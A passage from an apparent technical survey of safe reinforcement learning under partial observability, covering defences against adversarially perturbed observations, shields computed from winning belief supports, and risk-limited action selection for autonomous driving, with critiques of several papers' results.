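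The two kinds of uncertainty need different remedies. More crossings would correct the estimate, but no number of them would reveal whether a car is behind the lorry this time. To avoid a collision, the agent has to look or yield. Missing data need a separate warning signal, such as disagreement between several independently trained networks.

Q-learning's estimates are also far too high at first, and convergence can take millions of steps, according to *ADDQ* (2025), which adapts double Q-learning to return distributions. If the whole distribution is too high, taking its lower tail will not make the agent safe.

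### Readings altered by an adversary

Someone who tampers with a sensor can choose the reading that does the most damage, unlike an obstruction that happens to hide a car. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) models this tampering as a state-adversarial MDP. An adversary replaces the agent's reading of the true state s with a state from an allowed set B(s), such as all states within a distance ε of s. The agent acts on the altered reading, but the reward and next state still depend on the true state.

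Zhang and colleagues argue that a POMDP cannot represent this, because its observation probabilities are fixed in advance. Suppose an adversary silences the engine sensor whenever a car is coming. Silence then carries almost no information, so the correct probability of a car after silence is 0.04. An agent with the ordinary filter computes 0.005 and goes, so its actual risk is eight times its estimate.

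*On Minimizing Adversarial Counterfactual Error in Adversarial RL* (Belaire, Sinha and Varakantham, 2024) notes that the problem becomes an ordinary POMDP once the adversary follows a fixed policy. An agent that knew about the silencing could compute the 0.04 and look. But the agent usually doesn't know, and the adversary can respond to whatever the agent does. The set of possible states is more robust here than their probabilities, because {clear, coming} is correct with or without the tampering.

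For a fixed agent policy, Zhang and colleagues show how to compute its value against the worst possible adversary. Finding the best policy is harder. They prove that no fixed policy may be best from every starting state, and that choosing actions at random can beat every deterministic policy. In their three-state example, the policy that is optimal without an adversary gets no reward, because the adversary can always trigger the wrong action. Random actions get some reward because they don't depend on the agent's observations.

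SA-DQN, a practical method for deep Q-networks, adds a training penalty whenever an allowed alteration to the observation could change which action has the highest Q-value. On the Atari game BankHeist, altering each pixel by at most 1/255 of its range cut an ordinary network's score from 1,308 to 56. One version of SA-DQN scored 1,245 without alterations and 1,006 with them.

Consistency training works when neighbouring states require the same action, but at the junction they don't. A network that always goes is as consistent as one that always yields, so the penalty does not favour yielding. Belaire and colleagues make the related criticism that consistency training makes successful attacks rarer but does not reduce the harm they cause.

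### Pessimistic Q-learning

Sun and Zheng (2024), in *Belief-Enriched Pessimistic Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations*, apply the worst-case rule to the states that an altered reading could conceal. The agent sees the true state during training but not afterwards. Each training step works as follows:

1. For any reading, the agent's policy lists the true states within distance ε of it and picks the action with the highest worst-case Q-value over that list.
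2. A simulated adversary, which knows this policy, picks the allowed reading that leads the agent to the action with the lowest Q-value in the true state.
3. The agent acts on that reading, with some random exploration, and observes the reward and the next true state.
4. It updates Q(s, a) towards r + γQ(s′, a′), where a′ is the action it would choose from the altered reading of s′.

Step 4 avoids the mistake about creeping. If the agent still cannot tell "clear" from "coming" after creeping forward, a′ leads to −100 in one of the two states, so the worst-case score of creeping falls to −100.

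The list of states within ε of the latest reading can be needlessly long, which makes the agent too cautious. Sun and Zheng shorten it by updating it like a belief support, keeping only reachable states within ε of the new reading. For example, suppose readings of an oncoming car's distance can be wrong by up to 10 metres, and the car approaches by 10 to 15 metres per step. If the first reading is 70 metres, the car is 60 to 80 metres away, so one step later it is 45 to 70 metres away. If the next reading is 50 metres, that reading alone puts the car 40 to 60 metres away, but combining it with the earlier range narrows this to 45 to 60 metres. An agent that needs a gap of 45 metres can then go, but it would have to wait if it used only the latest reading.

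In large problems, the agent cannot compute this list exactly. Sun and Zheng approximate it with a recurrent network and particles for numerical states. For images, they use a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise, to generate several cleaned-up versions of the picture. The agent takes the minimum over only these guesses, so if none of them includes the oncoming car, it is not protected against that car.

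Sun and Zheng tested their agents on a gridworld, where the agent looks for gold and must avoid a bomb, and on the Atari games Pong and Freeway. They compared these agents with an ordinary deep Q-network, SA-DQN, and WocaR-DQN, which adds an estimate of the worst-case reward to training. The table gives average scores over ten episodes, first without an adversary and then with a trained adversary making the largest alterations tested.

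| Agent | Gridworld | Pong | Freeway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary deep Q-network | 156.5 / −35.9 | 21 / −21 | 34 / 0 |
| SA-DQN | 20.8 / −67.8 | 21 / −20 | 30 / 0 |
| WocaR-DQN | −63 / −63.2 | 21 / −21 | 31.2 / 21.6 |
| Pessimistic, with belief | 163 / 177.2 | 19.9 / 19.3 | 28.8 / 28.8 |

The pessimistic agents lost almost nothing to the adversary, although they scored slightly lower than the others on the two Atari games when no adversary was present. Ten episodes is a small sample, and the gridworld scores varied widely. Against a different adversary in the gridworld, the pessimistic agent averaged 114, with a standard deviation of 114. WocaR-DQN's score of 21.6 on Freeway is less impressive than it looks, because the agent had learned to move forward whatever it saw.

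Tests with parts of the method removed suggest that the shorter list of possible states matters more than the worst-case rule. In the gridworld, under one of the strong attacks, the full method scored 176. An agent that used a belief but no worst-case rule scored 45.7, and one that applied the worst-case rule to every state near the reading scored −71, below the ordinary network's −53. In Pong, cleaning up the images without the worst-case rule gave a score of 18.8, and adding the rule raised it only to 19.3, a difference well within the noise. The comparison is a little unfair to the worst-case rule on its own, because Sun and Zheng used an agent trained with the short list and gave it the long one only at test time.

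Sun and Zheng also prove a bound on how much value pessimism can lose compared with the best policy in the absence of an adversary, but it is too loose to be very informative about the junction. The bound grows with ε and with how sharply rewards change between neighbouring states. If "clear" and "coming" are one unit apart, the reward for going changes by 110 over that distance. With ε equal to 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, the bound allows a loss of more than 37,000.

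The method also requires training in an environment that nobody has tampered with. The diffusion model slows the agent's decisions, although a faster version recovers much of the speed. The experiments report rewards, not how often the agent reached the bomb, so they give only indirect evidence about safety.

### Newer defences

Belaire and colleagues try to avoid the over-caution of the worst-case rule by keeping a probability distribution over the true states that could have produced a reading. They measure the gap between what a policy would earn if the reading were true and what it earns under this belief, and they train the agent to earn reward while keeping the gap small. At the junction, after a reading of "clear", the gap is 110p for going, 6p for looking and zero for yielding. If the agent subtracts λ times the gap, going scores 10 − 110λp and looking scores 9 − 6λp. These are the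 CVaR formulas with λ in place of 1/α, so this agent also goes if it believes a collision is sufficiently unlikely.

*Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error* (2025) observes that the true state and the altered reading usually share the same best action, which suggests that the ordinary optimal policy is already robust. The two may share a best action at most moments of a video game, but they don't at the junction, where the agent should go if the road is clear and yield if it isn't.

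Li and colleagues computed guaranteed lower bounds on a policy's exponential utility when an adversary has a limited budget for altering readings. Agents trained to be risk-averse generally had better guarantees than agents trained to maximize expected return, especially when the budget was large. But too much risk aversion made the policies so conservative that the lower bound fell.

All these defences depend on a correct description of what the adversary can do. *Belief-Enriched Pessimistic Q-Learning* limited its adversary to small changes in each pixel, and *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) still assumes that a reading lies within a fixed distance of the true state. *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that defences had looked strong partly because such small changes rarely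 alter what an image means. Realistic changes that did alter the meaning cut rewards by more than half, even for the most sophisticated defences. If a change removes a pedestrian from the image, the pedestrian may be missing from every state the agent considers, in which case taking the minimum over those states offers no protection.

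## Shields that allow only actions safe in every possible state

The worst-case rule made the waiting car yield when it could safely have looked, because the rule guarded against a small loss of reward in the same way as a collision. A shield handles safety separately from reward by removing every action that could lead to an unsafe state, however unlikely. The agent then uses ordinary Q-values to choose among the remaining actions.

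At each step, a shielded agent does the following:

1. It updates its belief support from its last action and observation.
2. It looks up the actions that the shield allows for that support.
3. It masks all other actions, so that it can't choose them even when exploring at random.
4. It takes the allowed action with the highest Q-value, or occasionally another allowed action in order to learn.

The agent must also leave banned actions out of the maximum in its Q-learning target. It never tries a banned action, so that action's Q-value never changes from its initial value. If every Q-value started at 50 and the maximum included banned actions, the road leading to the junction would keep a value near 50.

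With creeping included, the shield for the junction looks like this:

| Belief support | Go | Yield | Look | Creep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {clear, coming} | banned | allowed | allowed | banned |
| {clear} | allowed | allowed | allowed | allowed |
| {coming} | banned | allowed | allowed | allowed |

The car starts in the top row because the lorry hides the road. At p = 0.005 it looks, which has a value of 8.97, and then moves to one of the other rows depending on what it sees.

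The shield has to ban creeping while the car can still yield, because after creeping, neither going nor reversing is safe in both states. A check that looked only one step ahead would ban going but allow creeping, because creeping itself hits nothing. If the car already knows the state, creeping is harmless, because the car knows whether to go or reverse afterwards.

### Winning belief supports

To fill in the table, the designer must know which supports the agent can still stay safe from. A belief support is winning if some policy starting there has zero probability of ever entering an unsafe state and, if the task has a goal, reaches the goal with probability one. The shield allows an action only if every support that could result from it, under any possible observation, is also winning.

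In a small problem without a goal, one can find the winning supports by elimination:

1. List every support that contains no unsafe state.
2. Cross out any support at which every action could lead to an unsafe state or to a support already crossed out.
3. Repeat step 2 until a full pass crosses out nothing.

At the junction, the first pass removes the support that the car reaches if it creeps without knowing the state. The second pass removes nothing, because the car can still yield or look from {clear, coming}.

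Junges and colleagues note that any subset of a winning support is also winning, since ruling out a state can't make the agent less safe. The union of two winning supports is winning if the same policy wins from both, but otherwise it may not be. After creeping, the car can win from "clear" alone by going and from "coming" alone by reversing, but it can't win if both states are possible, because it has to choose one action for both. A designer therefore can't build a shield by checking each possible state separately, as if the agent could see it. That would let the car creep, which is the same mistake that QMDP makes.

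Probabilities don't matter here because the requirement is zero risk. From a belief b, the risk of a policy is

Σ_s b(s) × Pr(the policy reaches an unsafe state from s).

No term is negative, so the sum is zero only if the risk is zero from every state with b(s) above zero. Lowering b(coming) from 0.5 to one in a billion therefore doesn't change which actions the shield allows, but lowering it to zero does. The same is true of transition and observation probabilities, because the probability of any one path into an unsafe state is a product of them, which is zero only if one of them is zero.

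Whether the agent can reach a goal with probability one also depends only on which transitions are possible, as long as the number of states is finite. Suppose a robot has a one in ten chance of getting through a stiff door on each try. The chance that it is still outside after 50 tries is 0.9^50, or about 0.5 per cent, and approaches zero with further tries. If the chance of getting through were one in a thousand, the robot would probably take longer, but it would still get through with probability one. Junges and colleagues distinguish this from certainty, because it is possible that the door never opens, even though the probability of that is zero.

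*Ensuring Logic in the Fog* (2026) extends winning supports to goals written in temporal logic, which can express requirements such as repeatedly returning to a charging point. For these goals, information about supports is not enough, and one must also check that a single policy wins from all the underlying states.

### Finding winning supports with a satisfiability solver

Eliminating supports by hand soon becomes impossible. When each state produces one fixed observation, only states with the same observation can share a support, and n such states form 2^n − 1 supports. Junges and colleagues use a maze called Obstacle that has 37 states and 1.1 billion supports, the number that 30 states with the same observation would form. A version with 65 states has about 3 × 10^17 supports.

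Deciding whether a support is winning is EXPTIME-complete, so on the hardest problems the running time of any method must grow faster than any polynomial in the size of the model. A winning policy can also need an amount of memory that is exponential in the number of states. Junges and colleagues avoid listing the supports by searching for simple policies and combining them:

1. Their program writes a logical formula that describes a policy based only on the current observation. Its variables record which actions the policy may take after each observation and which states it could then reach. The formula requires that no reachable state is unsafe and that every reachable state has a path to the goal.
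2. A satisfiability solver, a program that searches for values that make a formula true, looks for such a policy. If it finds one, the reachable states that share an observation form a winning support.
3. The program adds a shortcut to the formula, which lets the agent switch to a known winning policy whenever it is in a support from which that policy wins.
4. The solver looks for a policy that wins from a support not yet covered. The program repeats steps 3 and 4 until the solver finds nothing new.

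Finding a policy without memory is NP-complete. This is still hard in the worst case, but satisfiability solvers often handle such problems quickly.

The shortcuts matter because policies without memory are often too simple. In one example, a maze has a corridor along the top and three passages leading down from it. The goal is at the bottom of the middle passage, and the bottoms of the other two are unsafe. Halfway down, all three passages look the same. An agent that might be in the left or right passage has to go up from there, but once it reaches the same point in the middle passage, it has to go down. No policy without memory can do both. With a shortcut, the solver only has to find the first move, because it already has a winning policy from the corners above.

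Every support that the program finds is winning, but it may stop before it has found them all. A missing support makes the shield ban some safe actions but never lets an unsafe one through. Junges and colleagues report that the program found the largest possible winning region on their benchmarks. However, the exact method they compared it with finished on only three of the twelve benchmarks within limits of 15 minutes and 6 gigabytes of memory. On those three, the exact method took between 6 and 400 seconds, and the program took between 2 and 19.

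### What the partial model must contain

The shield needs only a partial model that gives the possible starting states, the states each action can lead to, and the observations each state can produce. It needs no rewards or probabilities.

For avoidance, the model must include every transition that can really occur, and extra transitions don't make the shield unsafe. Carr, Junges and colleagues define this condition correctly, but the sentence that introduces their theorem reverses it, requiring only that every transition in the model exist in reality. The reversed condition fails in the junction example, because a model in which the road is always clear contains only real transitions, but its shield lets the car drive out in front of traffic.

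The model must also include every observation that is possible in each state. If it wrongly leaves out the chance that the engine sensor misses an approaching car, one silent reading removes "coming" from the support. The shield then allows the agent's car to go, with a collision risk of 0.5 per cent.

If the agent must also reach a goal, the model's transitions have to match the real ones exactly, as in the example of the broken-down lorry. The agent must also be fair, meaning it takes every allowed action infinitely often in any support it visits infinitely often. Junges and colleagues observe that most reinforcement learning policies are fair because they randomise over all actions. A Q-learning agent does this while it explores, but a trained agent that always takes the action with the highest Q-value is generally not fair. With bad enough Q-values, it could look at a clear road forever,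 though it would still never collide.

Even a fair agent can take any number of steps to reach the goal. Carr, Junges and colleagues mention that designers can instead compute shields for reaching the goal within a fixed number of steps.

### Learning with and without a shield

Carr, Junges and colleagues computed shields with the solver-based method and tested them on six tasks in small grid worlds. The table combines their computing times with the counts of supports from Junges and colleagues.

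| Task | What the agent must do | States | Supports | Shield computed in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rocks | deliver a valuable rock and collect no dangerous one | 331 | 3.5 × 10^5 | 19 s |
| Refuel | cross the grid without hitting an obstacle or running out of energy | 270 | 5.6 × 10^14 | 6 s |
| Evade | reach an exit without being caught by a faster robot | 4,232 | 1.1 × 10^8 | 142 s |
| Avoid | reach the far corner while keeping away from patrolling robots | 5,976 | 1.1 × 10^15 | 167 s |
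| Intercept | catch a robot before it leaves by one of two exits | 4,705 | 6.4 × 10^10 | 116 s |
| Obstacle | find the way out of a maze with traps | 37 | 1.1 × 10^9 | 2 s |

Refuel has far fewer states than Evade but millions of times more supports, because many of its states look alike.

The researchers trained deep Q-networks, double deep Q-networks and three methods that adjust a policy directly: REINFORCE, proximal policy optimisation, and soft actor-critic with a recurrent network. They ran each method with and without a shield, and with either the raw observation or the belief support as input. REINFORCE trained for 5,000 episodes and the other four for 100,000 steps.

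The violation counts are for REINFORCE, averaged over the six tasks. An episode can contain at most one violation.

| Training | Violations during learning | Violations after learning |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield throughout | 0 | 0 |
| Shield switched off suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Shield switched off gradually | 27 | 5 |

Without a shield, 63 per cent of training episodes contained a violation. With a shield, none did, as the theorem predicts when the model is correct. The shields came from models of the grid worlds in which the agents trained, so this result confirms that the software works but doesn't test whether a designer could write an adequate model of a real road.

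The effect on learning is less certain. In Obstacle, an unshielded agent moving at random crashes after about 12 steps. With a shield, it can't crash and finds the exit after about 47 steps, so it gets the reward for reaching the exit much more often and learns faster. In Avoid, unshielded agents settled in a corner that the patrolling robots never reach, for an average reward of −100, when the best possible was 991.

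Giving agents extra rewards for approaching the goal sped up learning at first, but it seemed to encourage unshielded agents to take risks and could lower their final performance.

Giving an agent the belief support as an input helped less than shielding it. In Obstacle, a shielded REINFORCE agent that saw only raw observations needed roughly 2,000 episodes to learn how they related to its values, while one that received the support learned quickly. In another test, an unshielded agent received the raw observation, the support and the list of actions that a shield would have allowed. It still performed far worse than a shielded agent with only the raw observation, evidently because having the list didn't stop it from trying unsafe actions.

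To phase out the shield, the researchers trained with it for 1,000 episodes and then applied it with a probability that fell from 1 to 0. During the transition, the agent occasionally took a banned action and received the penalty. The count of 27 violations is low partly because the fading shield still blocked many unsafe actions. The count of five after learning is better evidence that the agent had learned to avoid danger on its own, but those violations also show that the guarantee ends when the shield is removed.

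### Weak results for deep Q-networks

Carr, Junges and colleagues describe one collision of an unshielded deep Q-network in the Obstacle maze. The agent might have been in either of two columns. Its estimated Q-values were 784 for moving south, 733 for west, 687 for east and 606 for north, so it moved south. It moved south again on the next step, hit a trap and received −1,000. When its belief support contained only the more dangerous column, the network's estimates were −456 for south and 499 for west. The network had learned that south was bad in that column, but the benefit of south in the other column outweighed this, so the agent made a move that a shield would have banned.

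With a shield, deep Q-networks and double deep Q-networks never enter an unsafe state, because the shield's guarantee doesn't depend on how the agent learns. But both struggled to converge to the best policy. The researchers suggest that the networks had too little data to interpret the belief support, which is the set of states the agent could be in.

The network may be another cause. The paper lists one hidden layer of 100 units with no activation function, the non-linear step normally applied between layers. If the experiments used that setting, the network could only add up a separate contribution from each input, so it couldn't learn that a combination of possible states calls for a different action. The researchers also didn't tune the settings for every method and task. These results are therefore weak evidence against combining shields with Q-learning, but the main evidence that shields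 speed up learning comes from REINFORCE, which doesn't learn Q-values.

### Shielding a planner

A shield can also restrict an agent that plans instead of learning. Sheng, Parker and Feng combined shields with partially observable Monte Carlo planning (POMCP) in *Safe POMDP Online Planning via Shielding*. At each step, this planner samples a possible state from a set of particles and simulates a future from there. It repeats this many times, 40,000 in their tests, and then takes the action with the highest estimated return.

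The simplest way to shield the planner is to remove banned actions from the options for its first move before it starts to search. Its simulations can still include banned actions at later steps, which distorts the value estimates. Suppose the car can turn onto a side road worth 8 or drive on to a junction where p is 0.005 and it has no way to look. A planner that shields only its first move simulates going at the junction, estimates a value of 9.45, and drives on. At the junction, the shield bans going, so the car must yield and receives a reward of 4. If the planner had also applied the shield inside its simulations, it would have valued the junction at 4 and taken the side road.

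Sheng, Parker and Feng tested both versions. They also compared one shield for the whole problem with a set of smaller shields, one for each part of the grid. The table shows average returns over ten runs. The brackets show how many times the unshielded planner visited unsafe states. None of the shielded planners visited an unsafe state.

| Task | States | No shield | One shield, whole search | Small shields, first move only | Small shields, whole search |
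|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle, 9 × 9 | 82 | 974 (1.9) | 962 | 939 | 964 |
| Refuel, 6 × 6 | 272 | 861 (20.4) | 940 | 913 | 918 |
| Refuel, 12 × 12 | 1,081 | −199 (192.1) | no shield within an hour | −248 | 934 |
| Rocksample, 9 × 9 | 1.2 million | 1,008 (1.9) | no shield within an hour | −119 | 540 |

In every reported comparison, shielding the whole search gave a higher return than shielding only the first move. On the larger Refuel grid, a planner that kept entering unsafe states without the shield reached its goal with it. On Rocksample, the shield kept the planner safe but reduced its return by almost half.

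Ten runs without a failure are weak evidence of safety, because they are compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a failure rate of up to 26 per cent per run. The planner also represents its support with particles, and the researchers acknowledge that it might overlook an unsafe state. With the initial 10,000 particles, it would miss a state that has a probability of one in 10,000 about 37 per cent of the time. An exact support computed from the partial model, like the one that Carr, Junges and colleagues use, would avoid this problem.

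### Splitting a large shield into parts

The computation needed for a shield rises steeply with size, so using small shields lets the planner handle a problem with over a million states. Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu apply the same idea to learning agents. They divide the model into parts, such as the four quarters of a grid, and add to each part the states just across its border. The solver computes a shield for each part separately. At every step, the agent looks up which actions each part's shield allows for the possible states in that part, and keeps only the actions that all the shields allow.

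The researchers prove that the combined shield never lets the agent enter an unsafe state, provided the parts together cover every state and every possible starting state. The table gives some of the computing times. The researchers stopped any computation that took longer than 100,000 seconds (about 28 hours).

| Task | States in the whole model | One shield | States in a part | Shields for all parts |
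|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle, 6 × 6 | 37 | 1 s | 26 | 2 s |
| Obstacle, 10 × 10 | 101 | 598 s | 50 | 55 s |
| Obstacle, 20 × 20 | 401 | timed out | 145 | 1,605 s |
| Refuel, 10 × 10 | 1,201 | 816 s | 651 | 150 s |
| Refuel, 16 × 16 | 4,609 | timed out | 1,235 | 860 s |
| Evade, 8 × 8 | 10,368 | 1,510 s | 2,501 | 213 s |
| Evade, 16 × 16 | not given | timed out | 14,501 | 9,601 s |
| Intercept, 10 × 10 | 9,690 | 1,861 s | 4,705 | 450 s |
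| Intercept, 16 × 16 | 49,235 | timed out | 10,032 | 4,601 s |

Splitting the model made the computation 4 to 11 times faster on the larger problems that both methods could solve. The largest model that the single shield could handle had 10,368 states, and the largest model of known size that the split shields could handle had 49,235, about five times as many. Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu's own figures therefore don't support their claim that splitting extends shields to environments "two orders of magnitude larger".

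The paper does not say how many states Evade has in total on a 16 × 16 grid. The 6 × 6 version has about 3.3 states for each pair of agent and robot positions. At that ratio, the 16 × 16 version would have roughly 214,000 states, about 20 times the single shield's limit. In Obstacle, nearly all the states look alike, so counting supports instead of states would make the gain far larger than a factor of 100, which doesn't match the claim either.

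The agents with split shields had no violations. They reached the goal in 75 per cent of runs during learning, compared with 90 per cent for a single shield and 25 per cent for no shield. After learning, both kinds of shielded agent succeeded in 95 per cent of runs, and the unshielded agent in 40 per cent. The unshielded agent's violation counts, 3,153 and 1,023, are identical to those in the earlier study, although that study averaged over six tasks and this one uses four. They appear to have been carried over, so they shouldn't count as a second measurement.

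The proof also leaves a gap at the borders between parts. Suppose a designer puts the junction's waiting states in one part and the states after creeping in another. The shield for the waiting states treats the states across the border as harmless end states, so it allows creeping. The shield for the other part then finds no safe action and bans every action. The combined shield has never chosen an action that leads to a collision, as the theorem requires, but the car is stuck in the road between the van and the traffic, as it would be with a shield that checks only one step ahead.

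Sheng, Parker and Feng close this gap by working backwards from the goal. In their method, a square across the border counts as a goal for one room only once it is winning for the next room's shield. This can make the method too cautious. In one of their examples, a robot can be safe only by stepping back into the previous room and trying again until it slips two squares forward and lands in a better place. Each room's shield needs the square in the other room to be winning first, so neither computation can start, and the method rejects a plan that a single shield would allow.

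### When the shield blocks too much

A shield treats an unlikely danger the same as a likely one. Suppose the camera at the junction mistakes an approaching car for a clear road once in a million times. If p = 0.005 before looking, the chance that a car is coming after a clear picture is five in a billion. The shield still bans going because "coming" remains in the support, so looking no longer helps. The agent yields and receives a reward of 4 instead of 8.97.

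Allowing only actions that are safe in every possible state is a serious limitation for agents that rely on neural networks for perception, since such a network might mistake almost any state for another. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* raises this objection to the shields of Carr, Junges and colleagues, calling them sound but possibly too conservative to be usable.

When a shield of this kind seems too strict, the cause is arguably the zero-risk requirement rather than the shield itself. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) point out in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* that a classical shield never interferes with an agent that already meets this requirement. They study fully observed problems, but the argument carries over when the shield knows every winning support. If a policy has zero risk, each of its actions leads only to supports from which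 the same policy still wins, so the shield allows them all. Allowing more actions therefore means accepting some risk, and Heck and colleagues prove that no shield for a risk limit above zero can both guarantee safety and never interfere with a safe policy.

*Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* takes this approach. It starts from a shield for an agent that can see the true state, and allows an action if that shield would probably have allowed it under every belief consistent with the data. This avoids the camera problem but appears to bring back the creeping problem. A car that can see which state it is in can creep safely in either one, so the shield would allow creeping with probability one.

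The shield's strictness mattered less in some experiments than in the junction example. In Evade, about nine in ten supports are winning, and the shield often banned nothing. When it did ban a move, the agent usually had an equally good one, or could scan the grid to shrink its support. The shield also barely improved the agent's reward there, because the collisions it prevented were already very unlikely.

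In Refuel, the safe policy turns back to recharge and may need several attempts to get across. When the researchers cut episodes to about 13 steps, unshielded agents often did better than shielded ones by risking running out of fuel. This advantage disappeared with longer episodes.

### Deadlocks and wrong models

A shield built from a complete list of winning supports always leaves the agent at least one action, as long as the agent starts in one of them. Deadlock can occur if the agent starts in a losing position, for example because someone switched on the shield after the car had crept forward. It can also occur if the solver missed some winning supports, since a support on the list might then have no allowed action unless the program checks for this, as the method of Junges and colleagues does. Finally, the agent may make an observation that is impossible under the model, which leaves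 its support empty.

A designer needs a fallback for these cases. Stopping works if the car is still behind the line, but once it has crept forward, no fallback is certain to be safe.

Building an adequate model can also take considerable effort and depends on the problem, according to *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which describes a software tool for computing shields. The paper suggests leaving out features irrelevant to safety, which makes the model smaller, and replacing random events with an opponent's choices, which makes the guarantee hold in the worst case. The tool builds the model automatically only for one family of grid worlds.

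*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) handles uncertain probabilities by defining shields on robust MDPs, whose transition probabilities can vary within a given set. A zero-risk shield does not need this if the designer has only misjudged how likely an event is, but it fails when the model omits an event that can happen.

An empty belief support at least shows that the model is wrong. If the model has no cyclists and the camera detects one, the car can stop and hand over control. But if the cyclist is hidden behind a lorry, nothing the car observes contradicts the model, and the shield will let the car proceed.

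## Restricting the agent to actions with low estimated risk

A shield that tolerates no risk keeps the car waiting even when the chance of a collision is five in a billion. To let the car cross, the designer has to accept some risk and set a limit on it. The agent then follows this rule at each step:

1. It estimates the collision risk of every action.
2. It keeps the actions whose risk is within the limit.
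3. It takes the action with the highest Q-value among them.
4. If no action is left, it falls back to the one with the lowest estimated risk.

The table applies the rule at a junction where the car can't look. Going has a collision risk of p, and yielding has none.

| Probability that a car is coming | No limit | Limit of 1 per cent | Limit of 0.1 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | go | go | go |
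| 0.005 | go | go | yield |
| 0.03 | go | yield | yield |
| 0.1 | yield | yield | yield |

When p is 3 per cent, going is worth 6.7 and yielding is worth 4, so the car would go if there were no risk limit. If the car can look first, a 1 per cent limit changes almost nothing, because a reward-maximising agent already looks whenever p is above 0.96 per cent.

Unlike a collision penalty, the limit doesn't depend on the other rewards. If yielding were worth 0 instead of 4, an agent without a limit would go at any p below 9 per cent, but one with a 1 per cent limit would still yield whenever p was above 1 per cent.

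### What the limit guarantees

The risk of an action depends on what the agent does afterwards. Bouton, Karlsson and colleagues (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Guarantees for Autonomous Driving*, assume that the agent takes the action now and then follows the safest possible policy. If the agent sees the full state and knows the transition probabilities, the collision risk is

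risk(s, a) = Σ_s′ T(s, a, s′) min_a′ risk(s′, a′),

where the risk is 1 in a collision state and 0 once the car has crossed. The equation resembles the one for Q\*, and a computer can solve it in the same way, by updating every entry repeatedly until the numbers settle. Bouton, Karlsson and colleagues compute the matching probability of success, which is the chance of reaching the goal without a collision.

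If the model is correct, an action within the limit leaves the agent at least one way to continue that keeps the total risk within the limit. But the agent may not continue that way, because at the next step it again picks the action with the highest Q-value among those within the limit. That action can add as much risk again, so the total risk of a trajectory can exceed 1 per cent even if every action is within a 1 per cent limit.

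The fallback has no bound on its risk. Suppose an action has a 10 per cent chance of taking the car to a spot where even the safest move has a 10 per cent collision risk, and is harmless otherwise. Its risk is 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 per cent, so it is within the limit. If the car does reach that spot, no action is within the limit, and the fallback has a 10 per cent collision risk. The original 1 per cent estimate already included this possibility, but if the model had missed the dangerous spot, no earlier estimate would have included it.

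*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) acknowledges that an agent using this kind of shield can reach states where the shield's guarantee fails, because the shield ignores the risk already taken. In those states, the shield allows every action that is almost as safe as the safest one. This seems sensible when two actions have risks of 2.00 and 2.01 per cent but very different rewards.

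The earlier *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (2018) uses a relative limit, blocking an action only if its risk exceeds the lowest the agent could achieve by more than a set amount. This always allows the safest action, but it does not bound the agent's actual risk. The agent could take an action with a 10 per cent risk if every alternative were worse.

### Computing the risk from a model

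Bouton, Karlsson and colleagues applied the rule to a simulated left turn at a junction without signals and required a success probability above 0.9999. They divided positions and speeds into a grid, computed the success probabilities in advance, and trained a deep Q-network that could choose only among the allowed actions. The table gives the collision rate and the average number of time steps to cross, from 10,000 simulations.

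| Policy | One pedestrian | One car | One of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice among allowed actions | 0.00% / 77.1 | 0.00% / 76.3 | 0.00% / 87.3 |
| Hand-written rule | 0.05% / 41.8 | 2.18% / 26.6 | 3.62% / 42.1 |
| Deep Q-network with a collision penalty | 0.63% / 22.7 | 0.20% / 14.8 | 0.96% / 22.2 |
| Deep Q-network with allowed actions only | 0.00% / 17.2 | 0.00% / 22.4 | 0.00% / 28.5 |

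Under the risk limit, the random policy had no collisions even though it had learned nothing. The safety therefore came from the limit, and the Q-values only made the car faster. Raising the penalty for the unrestricted network did not produce the same result. At the highest penalty, five times the reward for crossing, the network learned to stay where it started.

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Scene Decomposition for Navigating Complex Urban Environments*, Bouton, Nakhaei and colleagues extended the method from cars that could see everyone on the road to cars with noisy sensors and blocked views in heavier traffic. They began with a scene containing the agent's car, one other car and one pedestrian. Dividing positions into steps of 2 metres and speeds into steps of 2 metres per second gave about 23 million states. For each state s and each of four accelerations a, a program computed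 P_S(s, a), the probability of reaching the goal safely if the agent took that action and then followed the safest policy.

They then trained a deep Q-network in the same small scene with perfect observations. The network could take only actions with P_S above a threshold, or the safest action if none qualified. It received a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and no penalty for collisions, because the threshold was supposed to prevent them.

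The grid also introduces error, because real positions fall between grid points and the earlier paper estimates their success probabilities by interpolating between neighbouring points. Bouton, Karlsson and colleagues suggest a stricter threshold to allow for this, but the designer has to know how large the error is.

### A belief from five neural networks

On the road, the system needs a belief about what it cannot see. To form one, Bouton, Nakhaei and colleagues used five recurrent networks instead of a conventional filter. Each network receives the noisy observations and predicts the positions and speeds of the other car and the pedestrian, along with the probability that each is present. The researchers trained the networks on different portions of 3,000 simulated trajectories so that their predictions would differ. The five predictions together serve as the belief.

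This lets the networks learn how often cars appear from behind an obstacle, so nobody has to specify that rate in a filter. In one example, the predicted probability of a hidden car rises while the agent waits, because the simulator adds cars at a constant rate.

But five predictions represent a belief only crudely. The networks are trained to minimise squared error, so they learn to predict the average position. The hidden car is equally likely to be 20 or 60 metres away, so the average is 40 metres, where the car can't be. If the agent needs a gap of 30 metres, it will judge from this prediction that going is safe, but going will cause a collision half the time. Training five networks doesn't solve this, because they can all learn the same average. Differences between their predictions partly reflect the data each was trained on rather than where the car might be.

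### Splitting a busy junction into small scenes

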